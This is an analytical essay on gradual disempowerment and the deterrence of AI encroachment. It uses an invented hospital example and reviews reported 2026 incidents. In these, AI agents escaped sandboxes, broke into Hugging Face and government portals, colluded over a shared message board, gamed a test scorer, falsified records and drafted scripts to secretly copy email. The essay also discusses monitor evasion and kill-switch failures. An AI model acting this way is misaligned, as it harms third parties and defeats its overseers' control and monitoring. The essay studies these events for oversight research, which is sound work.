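Gradual disempowerment also makes deliberate encroachment harder to deter. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system manage its beds, staff rosters and drug orders. Patients wait less, and the system never exceeds its permissions. At first, switching it off for a week would cost the hospital $200,000 in overtime, and the coordinators who used to do the work would almost certainly get everything running as before. Over the next six years, those coordinators retire and the hospital doesn't replace them. Suppliers stop taking orders by telephone. The wards become so full that nobody could allocate the beds by hand.

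Now suppose an AI at the hospital takes something it was not granted. In Maass's model, the hospital will tolerate a loss of up to *r*/*v*, including any later losses it fears, where *r* is the cost of a shutdown and *v* is the chance that the shutdown restores the earlier position. The figures are invented.

| Year | Cost of a shutdown | Chance it restores the earlier position | Largest loss the hospital will tolerate |
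|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.2 million | 95% | $0.21 million |
| 2 | $1 million | 80% | $1.25 million |
| 4 | $3 million | 60% | $5 million |
| 6 | $6 million | 40% | $15 million |

The tolerable loss rises about seventyfold in six years, although the AI has taken nothing. Most of the rise comes from the damage a shutdown would do, which is thirty times higher, and the rest from the lower chance of recovery.

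Suppose the system trespasses by giving itself authority to approve its own software purchases, and the hospital estimates the total loss at $4 million. In the second year, a shutdown would save $3.2 million on average and cost $1 million, so the hospital would order one. In the fourth year, a shutdown would save $2.4 million and cost $3 million, so the hospital would tolerate the trespass. An AI too impatient to spend years making itself indispensable could install itself in the sixth year and have the same freedom as an AI that had spent those years doing so.

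Encroachment can also increase dependence. An AI trying to avoid shutdown might advise the hospital not to replace a retiring coordinator, and an honest AI might give the same advice because it would save money. An auditor who read only the advice could not tell which kind of AI had given it. The hospital therefore has reason to limit its dependence on the AI, whatever it believes about the AI's goals.

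The hospital could keep three coordinators at $100,000 a year each and have them run the wards without the AI one day a month. If that held the figures at their second-year level, the hospital would never tolerate a loss above $1.25 million. But a neighbouring hospital without coordinators could spend that $300,000 a year on nurses, and would probably look better managed until something went wrong.

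The harm from a shutdown also depends on which systems neighbouring hospitals use. If one hospital switches off its system for a week, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but if a fault forces forty hospitals to switch off the same system at once, there may be nowhere else to take them. Each hospital that buys the system makes a shutdown more dangerous for the others, but it has little reason to consider that when deciding whether to buy.

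### Would people notice and push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios underestimate how much people will resist. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out feedback that would slow the process down. In their scenarios, he writes, societies slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

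Workers have resisted new machines before, which suggests that people may also resist a gradual loss of control to AI. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters' demands for protective rules in 2023. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

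People may also act on what they expect to happen. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Predictions about AI could instead provoke opposition that prevents them from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp change in society caused by people's expectations of a technological breakthrough, which may then redirect or stop the technology.

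This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, although the trend is towards greater fragility. Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures at length and believe that people can still intervene. But Jedlička is right that neither account explains when organised opposition would succeed, though he doesn't claim to settle this either. He acknowledges that governments may suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupts them. He also warns that escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee that people will escape this one.

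Whether a strike succeeds may depend on when it happens. Strikes work because the employer needs the strikers, and gradual disempowerment removes that need. Workers therefore have the most leverage early on, when they have lost little and may see no reason to use it. The objection seems stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, where mass unemployment would give people an obvious grievance, than against one where people grow richer as they lose influence.

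Jedlička expects the spread of AI to create "AI-loyalists", who would side with it because their livelihoods depend on it, and he thinks emotional bonds with AI companions could lead others to defend it too. If so, dependence on AI would weaken the threat of shutdown for political as well as financial reasons. A health minister who could afford to stop the hospital system for a week might still lose an election for doing so.

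Organisations may also get rid of the people who would have noticed a problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and cut it. The paper calls this the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment. That seems too strong, because people could lose their wages and their value as taxpayers even if every institution paid close attention. But the mechanism does explain why giving someone the right to object may not be enough, since the hospital may abolish the post of the person who would have used it.

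Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. These differences would help people recover, since a country that still trained human coordinators could send some to a country that had none. They would help less if the countries that relied most on AI became much more powerful than the rest, the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

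Another objection is that people would own the AI systems and so keep control of what the systems produced. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Millidge (2025). England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages, but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy outgrew them. However, those entrepreneurs were also people, and they still needed human workers.

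### What measures of reliance can show

People can hand a job to an AI without losing control over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, available replacements, and institutions that can change the arrangement. It defines disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. The hospital in its sixth year is in trouble, but it could still hire and train coordinators if it had a year.

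*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, looks for cases where relying on an AI distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not authentically their own. It does not count deference as harmful in itself, since someone who takes good advice may lose nothing by it, so frequent advice-seeking would be weak evidence that people are losing control. The study also distinguishes these individual cases from the more permanent and structural loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it suggests a connection. If teams of people and AIs produced work that conflicted with human values but outcompeted people working alone, such work could come to dominate the economy. Counting individual cases could also miss structural dependence, since a patient whose bed and medicines depend on the hospital's AI may never have used a chatbot.

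National statistics have the opposite limitation. Labour's share of American GDP had long been stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, which is evidence that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale. But that share can stay almost unchanged while decisions pass from people to AI. The hospital's wage bill might fall by only 1 per cent after the coordinators left, even though the AI now made every decision about beds.

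Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs, the amount AIs spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. These would show how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. The hospital could find that out by switching its system off for a day every three months and recording the cost and the time it took to restore normal service. If staff needed two hours last year and nine this year, the hospital would know it was becoming less able to do without the AI, even if the AI had behaved perfectly.

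## How have developers and governments responded to AI trespasses so far?

A drill like the hospital's would show how quickly people can regain control when nothing has gone wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to regain control after their AI agents accessed systems without permission. Many of these trespasses began in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to limit what an agent can reach during training or testing.

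| Case | When the developer noticed | Response | What resumed | Later trespasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Not stated | Paused internal use and added monitoring | Limited internal use, some weeks before the disclosure | Minor lapses in tests |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first warning signs | Stopped the tests, deactivated the main model and paused some training for two weeks | Some research in August and the largest training run on 28 August | Yes, on 20 September |
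| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed 30 July | Up to four months after the earliest test | Stopped outside security tests and paused riskier training | Riskier training, after several weeks | A fourth case, disclosed by 9 September |
| Australia's Medicare portal, June | Not stated; public in September | Australian forensic investigation | Not applicable | Yes, the July and September cases |
| OpenAI's training escape, 20 September | Apparently the same day | Paused frontier training and internal use for 11 days | Both, on 1 October, without internet access | A minor one, disclosed 18 November |

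### A pause that worked

The mildest case involved a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour getting around its sandbox to post them on a public website.

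OpenAI paused the model's internal use and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When researchers replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then gave staff limited access again and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

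This is close to what the reassuring reading predicts, although the repair did not undo one effect. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but competitors in a contest to train a small language model efficiently had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This seems to have harmed nobody, but if the post had contained customers' data, withdrawing it would have done little to protect them.

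### Seven weeks of warnings

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators linked other agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on a shared server. By 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both problems around then.

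A security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents again. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

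OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems set off an alarm there on 19 July, and the company linked that activity to the intrusion a day later.

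Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. Staff had noticed the agents' misconduct at least three times before 19 July, so the threshold for responding was as much of a problem as detection. Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Another team had seen some of the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the messages' significance.

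OpenAI's response after 19 July was much stronger. It stopped the tests, cut research machines off from the network and rebuilt the affected systems. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred researchers from using it. Fortune (2026) reported that some training stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned runs remained on hold. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

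### The trespasses that followed or came to light

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty security tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that software one of the models planted had run on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported a fourth case on 9 September.

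In June an OpenAI agent also got into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this became public only in September. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and Australia opened a forensic investigation. Because this happened in the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in, it shows that the problem went beyond one badly designed test, but not that it came back after a fix.

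The escape on 20 September is better evidence of a problem returning. An OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had spent two months strengthening its sandboxes, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements had proved insufficient. OpenAI announced its second training pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that these agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information, and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

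OpenAI ended its pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the tests it ran during the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its new sandboxes. They moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The company also wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access blocked.

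On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, which had happened a few weeks earlier. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but was not sure.

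### What were the agents trying to get?

The Hugging Face case has the best evidence on motive, because OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with staff from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many of its tasks turned out to be impossible.

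The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them and disqualify any agent that had cheated. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, calling attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. On both accounts, the agents wanted to pass a test. They gained nothing from the attack, because the scorer OpenAI used did not check how they had obtained their answers.

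Hugging Face's investigators also saw no intent to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that in October, agents in an outside experiment probed a research organisation's live website after being told never to give up on an impossible task.

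Some agents did more than try to improve their own scores. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR found agents that risked failing their own tests so that others could learn from the result. Such cooperation could keep a slow campaign going after each participant had stopped running. But the agents they helped were mostly stuck on the same test, and activity fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July.

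No case made public so far shows an AI seeking lasting power, but little evidence on motive is available for most cases. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 7 per cent of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, but the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which makes that reasoning more credible evidence of their goals.

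The agents expected to be disqualified for cheating but cheated anyway. The penalty seems instead to have led some of them to try to hide their cheating. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, though in the examples METR saw, they wanted to fool the scoring program, not people. A company that threatens to shut down any agent whose log shows a theft might similarly get cleaner logs but no fewer thefts.

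There is little sign that the threat of shutdown kept these agents from attempting anything larger. Some refused to join the attack, but in the refusals OpenAI quotes, they call the hacking unethical or outside the task and do not mention shutdown. In Carlsmith's terms, these refusals show inhibition rather than failure aversion. Both readings of limited encroachment assume a misaligned AI that would attempt a takeover if it thought it could get away with it. Agents that only wanted to pass a test might not have tried to take over even if nobody could have switched them off.

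### Have developers made their threats more believable?

An AI that calculated its risks would give more weight to its overseers' behavior than to their written policies. Between May and July it could have observed that OpenAI's staff noticed misconduct and let it continue. Since then the company has deactivated a model and twice interrupted its most important work. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its willingness to accept these makes its threats more credible.

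OpenAI now also expects responders to its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This means somebody has to show that it is safe to continue, rather than argue for stopping, as would have been necessary during the test in June. The rule is a good answer to a fait accompli, but it covers only the most severe alerts, which small encroachments are less likely to set off.

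Anthropic moved in the other direction in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing development is different from switching off an AI that has misbehaved, and Anthropic later paused some training anyway. A promise with an honest exception may also be more believable than an absolute one that nobody expects the company to keep. But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when shutting down a useful system would hurt the company most. The exception depends on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, so an AI could not change it by behaving well or badly.

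Developers can also rewrite their rules just as the rules begin to matter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its main security document as its next model approached a critical level of hacking ability. The revision may make the rules stricter. But a company that can amend its own rules may lose little by doing so, unlike the defender in Levine and Ohanian's model, who suffers for breaking a promise.

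OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to making an AI's future depend on its conduct. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If the two models shared a goal, the older one would have lost little by being replaced. And an AI that wanted to be released would have learned only to behave well in tests.

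Governments have done more to improve detection than to require a response. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models, training data and monitoring systems, partly to meet its commitments under the accord.

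These assessors could find misconduct that the company has missed, but they will probably depend on its cooperation. METR has been open about this dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of four AI developers, any of which could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were hard to defend and not very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

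Better detection also does little unless managers act on what they notice, and American officials have differed on whether developers must do so. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. If such suits succeed, ignoring trespasses will become more expensive for developers, and their threats to respond will become more believable.

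The threat of shutdown is therefore more credible for conspicuous break-ins than it was in June. There is much less evidence about petty trespasses, which are the ones in dispute.

### Why a count of incidents decides little

Counts of incidents vary widely by source. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger by the cybersecurity company Manifold Security that lists 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. California's lawsuit alleges 80 at OpenAI alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches.

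A better count would not help much, because better monitoring increases the number of trespasses recorded. If agents commit 200 trespasses in a year and overseers notice 30 per cent, they will record 60. If the agents commit only 100 the next year and overseers notice 90 per cent, they will record 90, an increase of half even though actual trespasses fell by half.

Even a perfect count of trespasses could not show which reading is right, since we would expect many small ones under both. An audit of what the agents left behind would be more informative. Suppose someone thinks the two readings are equally likely, and that the audit has an 80 per cent chance of finding nothing if the reassuring reading is right and a 20 per cent chance if the alarming one is. A clean result would then move their odds to four to one in favour of the reassuring reading.

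Developers rarely publish enough for such a test. In Manifold's ledger, only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first action to the disclosure was 70 days. Outsiders usually can't tell whether two incidents involved the same fault, or whether an agent in the later incident used something an agent took in the earlier one.

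### Do the agents' gains last?

In the Hugging Face case, agents obtained a secret key on 13 July that let them create administrator accounts on OpenAI's server. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key in the earlier agents' files and used it to take administrator control again. Nobody had to plan this, since the earlier agents had left the key behind while trying to pass a test.

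The repairs of early July also did not change what the main model had learned in training. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages and cancelled their credentials, but OpenAI notes that the model had gone through training while both the message board and the internet access existed. The model's agents found new ways to get both back within a day of the restart.

OpenAI then rebuilt the compromised systems, cancelled the credentials and deactivated the model. No published report describes an agent later using anything gained in July, and the September escape relied on a separate configuration error. The gains therefore lasted for days or weeks, until people searched for them properly. So far, this favours the reassuring reading, provided the search found everything.

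### Are the responses getting weaker?

OpenAI's responses to trespasses grew stronger between May and September, whereas the alarming reading predicts that overseers will respond less as trespasses accumulate. The company did not stop the agents in May or June, interrupted its tests for two days in early July, and shut down a whole family of models later that month. After the September trespass, it paused its frontier training and internal use, apparently on the same day, even though that trespass was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face.

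This is the best evidence in the record for the optimist's claim that people learn from small failures. But it comes from one company during a few months of intense publicity, when lawmakers and journalists were asking what the company would do next. A better test would be a trespass that no outsider knew about, by an agent that the company could not easily do without. OpenAI was already giving up a good deal. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. If every new model required such a pause, managers might start looking for reasons to treat an alert as minor.

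### Is control getting harder to restore?

The evidence on this question is more worrying. In February and March, METR judged that agents inside four leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to remove. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months, as agents became more capable.

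Later events partly support that forecast. In July, OpenAI took ten days after the first alarm to find and shut down the last known version of the model family. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed in the September incident, and OpenAI has since improved its shutdown systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw, found earlier in the year, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

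OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But Greg Brockman, the company's president, has warned that such monitoring may work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

People have regained control in every case so far. The September pause was slightly shorter than July's, but that is weak evidence of a trend, because OpenAI had far more to repair in July and could have restarted sooner or later in either case. Better measures would be how long each agent kept running after the order to stop and how much unauthorised access investigators found afterwards. If those figures rose from one incident to the next, they would support the alarming reading even if every incident ended in a successful shutdown.

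Some people close to these events doubt that there will be many more chances to measure this safely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in September that a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The agents in July had trouble even coordinating with one another, but if he is right about the pace, developers that improved their response after each incident would have until some time between March and September 2027 to get it right.
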